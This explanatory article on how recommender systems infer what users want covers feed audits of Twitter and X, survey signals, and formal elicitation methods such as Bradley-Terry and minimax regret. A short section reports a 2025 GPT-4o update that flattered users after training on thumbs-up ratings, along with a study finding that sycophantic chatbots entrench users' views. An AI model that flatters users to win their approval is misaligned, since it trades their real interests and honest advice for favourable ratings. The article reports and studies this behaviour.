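The perverse and indifferent explanations look absurd, but preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. The program must be able to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three explanations are hardly any longer than that, because each needs only the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "she values whatever she does".

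We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of goals from its exact opposite. We can turn the sensible explanation into the perverse one by reversing the values and having her pick the worse option instead of the better one, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. We could do the same to the explanation based on temptation, or to any other.

A realistic account would also have to specify when people give in to temptation and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such accounts are longer than the absurd ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the absurd ones. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

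### Assumptions that narrow the answer

One way to get a unique answer is to assume that people usually choose what is better for them and make only random mistakes. The model of choice used earlier for films b and c does this. If a viewer watches another video on 80% of nights and stops on the other 20%, the model puts the difference in value at

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39

in favour of watching. If she is actually giving in to temptation on most nights, the answer has the wrong sign, and more data will only make the system more confident in it.

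Two different assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion about the viewer in the table. The first is that her morning choices show what she prefers, which rules out the perverse and indifferent explanations. The second is that another video is worth as much to her at night as in the morning, which rules out the sensible one. Together they leave temptation as the only explanation. Without the second assumption, she might like videos more at night, and we can't tell from her behaviour whether she does. Even with both assumptions, we learn only that watching at night is a mistake, not how bad it is.

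Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as choosing well and can't come from observation alone. The methods for separating value from temptation also depend on these assumptions. For example, the two-system model counts the reflective system's preferences as the user's own.

People rely on similar assumptions to understand each other. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A programmer might build that assumption into an algorithm without noticing. Their example that moral values matter more than tastes is easier to dispute. A platform could safely assume that most people don't systematically choose what they like least, which would rule out the perverse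 explanation. Deciding which late-night videos were mistakes to watch requires much more contentious assumptions.

Information about how a person reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, matching Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she was assessing the cards or Bob, provided we knew what the variables referred to. Because she is human, the closest we can come is to ask her, and we then have to assume that she knows her motives and reports them honestly.

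A recommender may identify users' preferences correctly and still not act in their interests. Gorman and Armstrong simulated recommenders that chose a video each day for each of 150 users. Whether users finished a video depended on how well it matched their preferences and exploited their irrationalities. One recommender had perfect information about both and used it to get videos finished. Users finished 77% of its videos, but the average value to them was −2.4, compared with zero for what they could have done instead. Another recommender always chose the video that best fitted the user's preferences. Users finished only 46% of its videos, but the average value was about 3. A platform that compared the two by videos finished would therefore keep the first. The size of the difference in value depends on the formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose for users' wellbeing.

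## How far do engagement and stated preferences differ on real platforms?

Gorman and Armstrong knew how much each video in their simulation was worth to each user because they had written the formula. On a real platform, researchers have to ask users about the posts a system picked for them and compare those answers with their answers about other posts.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets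 in random order.

A feed could be full of anger because its owner follows angry people. Earlier studies that linked emotional posts to high engagement couldn't exclude this explanation. This study included chronological tweets to rule it out, and took both sets of tweets from the same person's account at the same moment.

For every tweet, participants reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the tweet's leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side.

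The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

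The engagement-based feed also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). Its tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

The engagement-based feed left users slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make users happier and less angry, since platforms test their feeds partly on whether users come back.

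Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. Yet users said they liked its tweets only slightly more than those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. Behaviour and stated preference therefore differed mainly on political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the twenty or so. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement-based feed.

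People may therefore use a feed built on stated preferences to avoid views they dislike. The researchers reduced this problem with a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. Hostile content then fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side.

The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them.

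Engagement may not fully explain what the feed promoted. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data by account. Because 76.7% of the participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar left-leaning participants. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the engagement-based feeds of 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but not in the engagement-based ones.

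Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, but the gain disappeared after controlling for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. These correlations don't show that Musk's attention caused tweets to spread, but they are a reason not to treat the 2023 feed as purely a record of what users engage with.

### Later evidence from X

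The audit covers one period, and the system has changed since. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared users' stated values with the values that posts expressed, such as caring, tradition and security, rather than asking users about individual posts. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts.

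They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. Among those posts, however, X's algorithm tended to promote those expressing values users ranked low, with a correlation of −0.15. The next table gives the figures by party, along with those for posts that users engaged with.

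| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

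Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of this. People often reply to argue, and under the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts would then be shown more of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, as the researchers acknowledge. They had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement.

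Values are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to read. A person who cares deeply about honesty may want to know about a fraud, even if the post describing it is full of greed.

The finding about replies raises a doubt about the rule Li and Gao proposed, which holds a post back until the model predicts enough replies and quotes. They treat replies as a sign of thought because writing one takes effort. Their data give this some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of the engagement with tweets linking to credible sites and 33% of the engagement with those linking to low-credibility sites. Both findings could be right, since a reply may indicate both that a post links to a credible site and that the person replying would rather not have seen it.

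In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Unlike the comparisons above, this experiment could show how using a feed for weeks affects people. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

Switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who had previously used the chronological feed. It had no significant effect on wellbeing or on hostility between the parties. Milli and colleagues had found that single tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, but those feelings may fade quickly or be too small to change a general attitude.

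Switching to the algorithm made people more conservative in their policy priorities and their views of current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching it off did not reverse this, probably because users kept following conservative activists whom the algorithm had recommended.

A chronological feed shows posts from accounts that the algorithm may have helped the user find, so audits that compare it with the algorithmic feed may understate the algorithm's influence.

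### Asking what people would ideally read

A person can want to see a post and still wish she wanted something else. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a recommender shows people what they wish they wanted.

The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They trained one model to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received a recommendation from the other ten, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

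The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. The scores are on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

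People in the ideal-preference group also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service. A platform would keep the actual-preference model if it counted clicks, but the ideal-preference model if it asked people whether they felt better off.

Participants had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it. This kept the results from reflecting only people who were already interested, but real users can close a worthy article after one paragraph. The experiment also involved a single recommendation, and people who say they would use a service again may not do so. The difference in how participants answered the question about using the service again was also small.

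For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 in late 2024 to learn how people explain the gap. Participants said they wanted high-quality news, yet often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. They blamed the feed for putting engagement before quality.

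Each participant then arranged a news feed for an invented person. Participants considered these feeds better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the person would find relevant or entertaining, rather than just picking the most serious articles.

The interviews can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. Choosing for someone else may reduce the temptation to show off good taste. But people may be stricter when choosing for an imaginary reader than when choosing for themselves after a long day.

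### Predicting survey answers

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how platforms predict users' survey answers. It summarises a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts.

The predicted answer becomes another term in the ranking score. In the earlier example with X's weights, a provocative claim scored 0.318 and a holiday photo 0.170. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth her time, and a 30% chance for the claim. If the platform gives this prediction a weight of 1, the photo ranks higher, by 0.770 to 0.618. With a weight of 0.4, the claim ranks higher, by 0.438 to 0.410. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the platform gives users' answers,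 as well as on the answers themselves.

The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Such weak predictions can still help when a platform ranks thousands of posts, because random errors tend to cancel out. But participants said that a model's accuracy could differ between kinds of content, such as cats and politics, and errors of that sort don't cancel out.

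Predicting survey answers can also reintroduce the problem that surveys were supposed to solve. If a model learns that people who watch a video to the end usually call it worthwhile, it will predict the same answer for someone who watched to the end and regretted it.

### Faults in the answers

Most likes and comments come from a small minority of users. Surveys have an advantage here because platforms can show them to a random sample. But, as with ratings, the people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, and surveying more people won't fix that if the response rate stays the same.

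Survey answers also depend on wording. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often get different results when they ask whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Indirect questions like the second are a standard way to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make us look good, but they measure what a user believes about other people. Asking "Would you ideally want to read this?" may increase social desirability bias, because it encourages respectable answers.

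The answer options in a survey can also hide differences. On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube addressed this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A platform can also pick the question that gives the answer it wants. Workshop participants said that a company could test different wordings until it found an innocuous question that justified a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way might be a sensible check on the survey, but the answers are then no longer independent evidence of what users want.

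Settings and buttons, such as "see less like this", let users state a preference without waiting for a survey. On most platforms, only a few per cent of people use them, but the rest are not necessarily satisfied. An internal document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in 2021 that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures how many people prefer not to see like counts.

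### Using one button to interpret the others

Rare feedback can still be useful if it helps a platform interpret common behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a way to do this and applied it to three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. The notifications recommended tweets, and users could press "See less often" if they didn't want them.

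The researchers treated value, V, as something hidden that is either 1 (the user values the tweet) or 0 (she doesn't). They then chose an anchor, meaning one action whose relation to value they were willing to assume:

P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

The model assumes that nobody presses the button on a tweet they value. It uses this assumption to estimate the value of every other action from how often that action occurs together with a button press (the anchor).

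As an example with invented numbers, suppose Twitter sends a million notifications, half of them unwanted, and users press "See less often" on 10,000. If they press it only on unwanted notifications, each unwanted notification has a 2% chance of getting a press. Suppose users also clicked on 200,000 of the notifications, and 2,800 of those got a press. If the 2% rate also holds for unwanted notifications that users clicked, then 2,800 ÷ 0.02 = 140,000 of the clicked notifications were unwanted. Only 30% of clicks would then be on notifications the user wanted, compared with 50% of all notifications.

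Twitter's data produced the same odd result because people often click on a notification to find out what it is, and only then decide they don't want it. Clicking therefore makes a press more likely, even among unwanted notifications. If the true rate of presses after clicks on unwanted notifications is 4%, then 2,800 ÷ 0.04 = 70,000 clicks were on unwanted ones, and 65% of clicks were on something valued.

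The estimates from Twitter's real data changed in the same way once the model included this link:

| Action | Estimated chance of value, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching the video | 25% | 77% |
| Following a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

The model can also learn from combinations of actions. Spending a long time on Twitter after a notification was stronger evidence of value if the notification had brought the user into the app (91%) than if she had clicked on it while already there (64%). A simple weighted sum can't capture this, because it gives each action a fixed weight.

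The method replaces dozens of arbitrary weights with a few assumptions, but its results depend heavily on them. To estimate how clicking affects use of the button, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random ones had any value and that half of the chosen ones did. They also set the overall share of valued notifications at 50%, though this mostly affects the scale of the results rather than their order.

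"See less often" may be an unreliable anchor, because someone might press it on a tweet she values after getting six notifications that day. A more serious problem is that people may regret a tweet without pressing anything. Someone who enjoys a furious argument and later wishes she had gone to bed won't press the button, so her reply will count as a sign of value in the model. This may partly explain why replies look like a good sign of value here but a poor one in Epstein and colleagues' data, although notifications in 2020 and feeds in 2024 may also attract different replies.

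Milli, Belli and Hardt considered using likes as a positive anchor, but that wouldn't necessarily be safer, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They checked that their estimates were in a sensible order and proposed comparing them with survey answers, but did not report such a comparison. The percentages therefore follow from the assumptions and don't measure how many people valued the tweets.

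### What it costs a platform

Platforms have a strong commercial reason to rank by engagement. In the 2020 election experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But few people propose replacing engagement with chronological order, so it is more useful to compare engagement alone with engagement combined with what users say.

There is little public evidence on whether users' survey answers are associated with long-term retention, meaning that users keep coming back, and Cunningham and colleagues say they know of none that is clear. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with retention. Others of their surveys were not, and the results depended on the wording and on how the company measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues' summary relies on accounts from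 people who build these systems, and they openly argue in it for using more signals such as survey answers.

Related experiments suggest that the answer depends on how long a company waits before measuring the results. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years.

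Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to approve its own. But both experiments used the companies' own judgements of quality rather than users' stated preferences, so they show only that an early loss of engagement needn't last.

The effect may also vary with what the platform demotes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how often those people liked and shared posts. This suggests that a platform could demote some of what users say they don't want without losing much engagement. The experiment doesn't show that ranking entirely by stated preference would have as little effect on engagement.

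Better retention wouldn't prove that users were getting what they want, but it would remove one of the platform's reasons for not asking them.

### Ratings of chat assistants

Chat assistants raise a similar problem, because companies can train them on users' ratings of their answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

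*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers from users. Because it had made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

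Experiments confirm that people rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

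A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but people can give one as quickly as a like. Someone rating advice about a quarrel also doesn't yet know how the quarrel will end.

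## How do formal methods of asking for preferences work?

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not how much she liked it or whether she would have preferred a different one. Formal elicitation methods ask more carefully chosen questions and use a mathematical model to estimate how much she values each option based on her replies.

### Comparing two items at a time

The simplest formal method is to ask "Which of these two do you prefer?", which avoids some of the problems with rating scales. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) describes research in which people responded differently to a scale from 0 to 10 than to one from −5 to 5, although both have eleven points, because negative labels seem harsher. People also take longer over finer scales and rate fewer items with them, even though they like the extra options.

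The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts comparisons into utilities. The probability that someone chooses item i over item j is

P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

where u_i and u_j are the values of the two items to her. This is the model of choice used earlier for films b and c. If the items are equally good, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as the gap grows.

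Suppose a viewer picks a documentary over a comedy in 75% of repeated comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between them:

u_i − u_j = ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10

Gaps in utility add up, so the model can also predict choices that nobody has asked about. If the viewer picks the comedy over a football match 75% of the time, the documentary's utility is 2.20 above the match's, and she should choose the documentary over the match 90% of the time. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 5 to every utility would leave them unchanged.

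The model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, which can be misleading. A person who always picks tea over coffee appears to have an infinitely strong preference, though she may care very little. Pooling people's answers can also hide differences between them. If 75% of 1,000 viewers choose a documentary, all of them may be wavering between it and a comedy, or 750 may always want the documentary and 250 always want the comedy. The estimated gap in preference between the two is 1.10 in both cases.

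Comparing every item also takes too long. A catalogue of 1,000 items contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, which would take a user 694 hours to compare at five seconds each. Sorting would let her skip many pairs, because if she prefers A to B and B to C, she doesn't need to compare A and C. But each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders, so even ideal sorting needs about 8,530 comparisons, or nearly 12 hours without a mistake. Finding only her favourite takes 999 comparisons, since each one eliminates only one item.

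Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that a system can usually make the best decision without knowing all of a user's preferences. Some preferences concern options that aren't available, and others would make too little difference to be worth asking about.

### Asking about features

One way to ask fewer questions is to learn what someone thinks of an item's features instead of the item itself. If items have six features with five possible levels each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. An additive model needs only 30 scores, one for each level of each feature, which it adds together to score an item.

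Market researchers often estimate such scores with conjoint analysis. They show people descriptions of products that differ in several ways, record which ones they choose, and calculate how much each feature contributed to the choices.

Suppose a podcast service finds that a twenty-minute episode is worth 1.10 more to a listener than an hour-long one, and that local news is worth 0.41 more to her than national news. The service can then predict how she would choose between an hour of local news and twenty minutes of national news. The local episode's value relative to the national one is 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69, so by the Bradley-Terry formula she would pick the local episode about 33% of the time.

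This prediction fails if the features interact. She may like long investigations of her town council but want only short bulletins about national politics. An additive model can't represent this, because it gives a twenty-minute episode the same bonus whatever the subject. A generalised additive model can represent it by giving each combination of length and subject its own score, while still scoring features that don't interact separately.

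Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, designed questions for models that rate an item by adding up scores for groups of its features. People struggle to weigh more than five or six features at a time, so most questions mention only a few and ask the user to assume everything else stays the same. The system still has to ask a few questions about complete items to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

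Features may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, give the example of someone buying a camera. She may not know which technical specifications she needs, but she knows whether she wants to photograph holidays or her children playing sport. A recommender that asks what the camera is for can work out the specifications itself.

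### A test of four questionnaires

Many services ask new users about their preferences because they have no behaviour to learn from yet. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi (2020), in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, compared four ways of asking. They first watched 23 people choose articles and images, and asked them to explain their choices. They used the explanations to build a questionnaire called TellY, in which people tick qualities they like, activities they enjoy, things that inspire them and their current goals, such as learning a language or living more sustainably.

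The researchers then randomly assigned 518 people to TellY or one of three common alternatives: choosing categories of interest, rating twelve sample items, or taking a short personality test. Afterwards, each person bookmarked at least three of twelve articles and three of twelve images. The researchers trained models to predict the bookmarks from the questionnaire answers. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lower when a model misses items someone bookmarked or wrongly predicts others.

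| Questionnaire | Median time | Reported effort (1–7) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 16 seconds | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Personality | 29 seconds | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| TellY | 38 seconds | 2.26 | 0.34 |
| Rating items | 55 seconds | 2.53 | 0.30 |

Rating items took more than three times as long as choosing categories and did not produce more accurate predictions. TellY produced the best predictions, but participants expected it to be less informative than either rating items or choosing categories. People may therefore be poor judges of which questions will help a system learn their preferences.

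TellY had an advantage because the researchers had based its options on what people said about the same twelve articles. It might do less well with a streaming service's whole catalogue. The test measured how well each questionnaire predicted which articles people would bookmark, not whether they were later glad to have read them.

### Reacting to an example

Someone who can't describe what she wants may still be able to say what is wrong with a suggestion. In a method called critiquing, the system recommends an item and the user asks for a change, such as a cheaper restaurant, a camera with more zoom or more upbeat music. The system then suggests another item, and the process repeats until she is satisfied.

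Each request gives the system partial information about a trade-off. A viewer who asks for something shorter than a three-hour epic may want the best film under two hours, or she may be willing to sit through two and a half hours of a masterpiece. Lowering the scores of long films is therefore safer than removing them all.

Boutilier and colleagues note that some features are subjective, so two listeners who ask for "more upbeat" music may want different songs. The first suggestion could also influence what the user chooses. A diner who is first shown a $60 restaurant and asks for something cheaper may settle on a $40 one and never see the $15 café she would have liked more.

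### Choosing the question with the highest value

A system can also calculate which question is most likely to improve its recommendation. The expected value of information is

Value of a question = expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer − expected utility of the best recommendation now

Suppose a streaming service has to recommend one of two films to a new viewer, a thriller with subtitles or a comedy without them. The service doesn't know whether she minds subtitles, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%.

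| | If she is fine with subtitles | If she dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the thriller | 8 | 2 |
| Value of the comedy | 6 | 6 |

If the service doesn't ask, it should recommend the comedy, which has a utility of 6, because the thriller's expected utility is only 5. If it asks about subtitles, it can recommend the thriller when she is fine with them and the comedy when she isn't. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, so the question is worth 1.

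Now suppose the same actor stars in both films, and the service could ask whether she likes him. If she does, each film is worth 1 more, and if she doesn't, each is worth 1 less. The comedy remains the better recommendation either way, so the question is worth nothing, even though her answer would help the service predict how much she will enjoy the evening.

Answering questions also takes time and mental effort. Boutilier's model subtracts this burden from a question's value, so the service should ask about subtitles only if the burden on the viewer is less than 1. The model also allows for mistaken answers. If 20% of answers to the subtitle question are wrong, a viewer who says she is fine with subtitles can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 from the thriller. The expected utility of asking is then 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.4, and the value of the question falls from 1 to 0.4. If a third of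 answers are wrong, the value falls to zero.

A system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too early. Suppose the thriller is also violent, and is worth 9 if the viewer minds neither subtitles nor violence, but 2 otherwise. She has a 50% chance of minding each, independently. After one favourable answer, the thriller is still worth only 5.5 on average, so the service would recommend the comedy, which is worth 6, and neither question has any value by itself. Asking both gives an expected utility of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.75, which is 0.75 better than not asking. To find such combinations, Boutilier treats the whole series of questions as a single planning problem.

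*Active Collaborative Filtering* applies the same reasoning to choosing which product a user should rate next and deciding whether the expected improvement is worth her trouble. A film that almost everyone loves would probably be a poor choice, since the system can already predict her rating.

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) notes that calculating the most valuable question to ask is generally infeasible when a service has millions of items, and proposes an approximate method. A large platform may want to ask one user a question mainly because her answer will improve recommendations for others. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this raises the issue of how to share the inconvenience fairly.

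### Limiting the worst case

The value of information depends on probabilities, such as the 50% chance that the viewer minds subtitles. If the system has no good basis for them, it can use minimax regret instead. For each item, it finds the most the user could lose if it recommended that item and a different one turned out to be better:

Maximum regret of x = the largest possible value of u(x′) − u(x)

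Here x′ is any other available item, and u is any utility function that fits the user's answers so far. The system recommends the item with the smallest maximum regret.

In the original example, the viewer could lose 4 if the system recommends the thriller, because she might dislike subtitles and get 2 instead of 6. She could lose at most 2 if it recommends the comedy, so the comedy is safer. Asking about subtitles would reduce the maximum regret to zero whatever she answered, while asking about the actor would leave it at 2.

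*RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the system keeps asking questions until the maximum regret of its best recommendation falls below a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, the final recommendation must be the user's favourite, as long as she answered correctly. But the basic method rules out every utility function that conflicts with an answer, so a single wrong answer can exclude the true one.

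Minimax regret can also be too cautious. If 99% of viewers were fine with subtitles, the thriller would be worth 7.94 on average, but the method would still recommend the comedy until the system asked the viewer about subtitles.

The system can stop asking questions while it still knows little about the user. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains that low regret for one set of options doesn't mean the system has learned someone's utilities accurately. Once a viewer has answered the subtitle question, the service can recommend the better of tonight's two films, but it still can't tell whether to recommend a film with that actor tomorrow. The paper is about choosing policies for several people when the available policies may change, so its method is designed to learn each person's utilities well enough to reuse them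 and combine them with other people's.

### Measuring strength of preference with gambles

To combine people's utilities, a system has to know how strongly they feel. The Bradley-Terry model only estimates this from inconsistencies in their choices. The standard gamble measures it more directly, by how much risk someone would take to get something better.

First, the system gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. It then offers the person a choice between an outcome in the middle, for certain, and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. If she is indifferent between them, the expected utility of the gamble must equal the utility of the certain outcome:

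u(middle) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Suppose a viewer can watch a decent comedy, or let a machine pick at random between her favourite film and the dullest one she knows. If she is indifferent between the two options when her favourite has a 70% chance of being picked, the comedy has a utility of 0.7.

Most people would struggle to name that percentage. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore prefer yes-or-no questions, such as "Would you rather have the comedy than a 50% chance of your favourite?" If she says yes, the comedy is worth at least 0.5, and the next question can use 75%. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers narrow it to about 0.03.

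This works only if people value a gamble at its expected utility, and many don't. Some dislike uncertainty itself, and people often give probabilities too much or too little weight. If the viewer treats a 70% chance as though it were 55%, she will be indifferent at 70% when the comedy is worth only 0.55 to her. The system will record 0.7, and more questions of the same kind will reinforce the error.

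The 0-to-1 scale also makes it hard to compare people. Someone who cares a lot about films and someone who will watch anything both give their favourite a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. Adding their scores treats the difference between those two films as equally important for both people. That is a judgement about fairness, and their answers can't support it.

Hypothetical questions are hard to answer. Perrault and Boutilier observe that people often answer more easily and accurately about a present or recent situation than about a more distant one. They apply this to home heating and cooling, where someone can say whether a room is comfortable now but may not know what she would want on a cold night next winter. Similarly, a streaming service could ask viewers about a film while they still remember it.

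### Conversations with language models

A questionnaire offers only the options its designers thought of, whereas a person talking to a language model can ask for "something like the last one, but less bleak". In 2023 Boutilier and colleagues saw this as a promising way to elicit preferences, but warned that systems would have to work out what such remarks imply and combine them with the platform's data on users' behaviour.

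That year, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues used language models to question people about their preferences, including what they liked to read. A model then predicted from each conversation how the person would judge new examples. Its predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also said that answering questions took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This can help someone describe what she wants, but the conversation may also change her preferences.

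In 2025, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues got less encouraging results when they gave 21 language models tasks that required discovering the preferences of simulated users. In 29% of cases, the answer a model tried to personalise suited the user less well than a generic one. The researchers had written the users' preferences in advance, so they could score the models exactly. Real people may be vaguer, change their minds or get tired of answering.

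A language model's questions can be fluent without being informative. It could have a pleasant conversation with our viewer about her favourite actors without mentioning subtitles. Combining the model with a method that calculates each question's value might prevent this, but the system would still need reasonable estimates of what the viewer might want and how her answers relate to it.

### Telling the feed what to show

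Users can also correct a recommender. Jugovac and Jannach describe how Amazon explained its recommendations and let customers exclude the items they were based on. A customer who had bought a toy for a nephew could then stop that purchase from leading to more toy recommendations.

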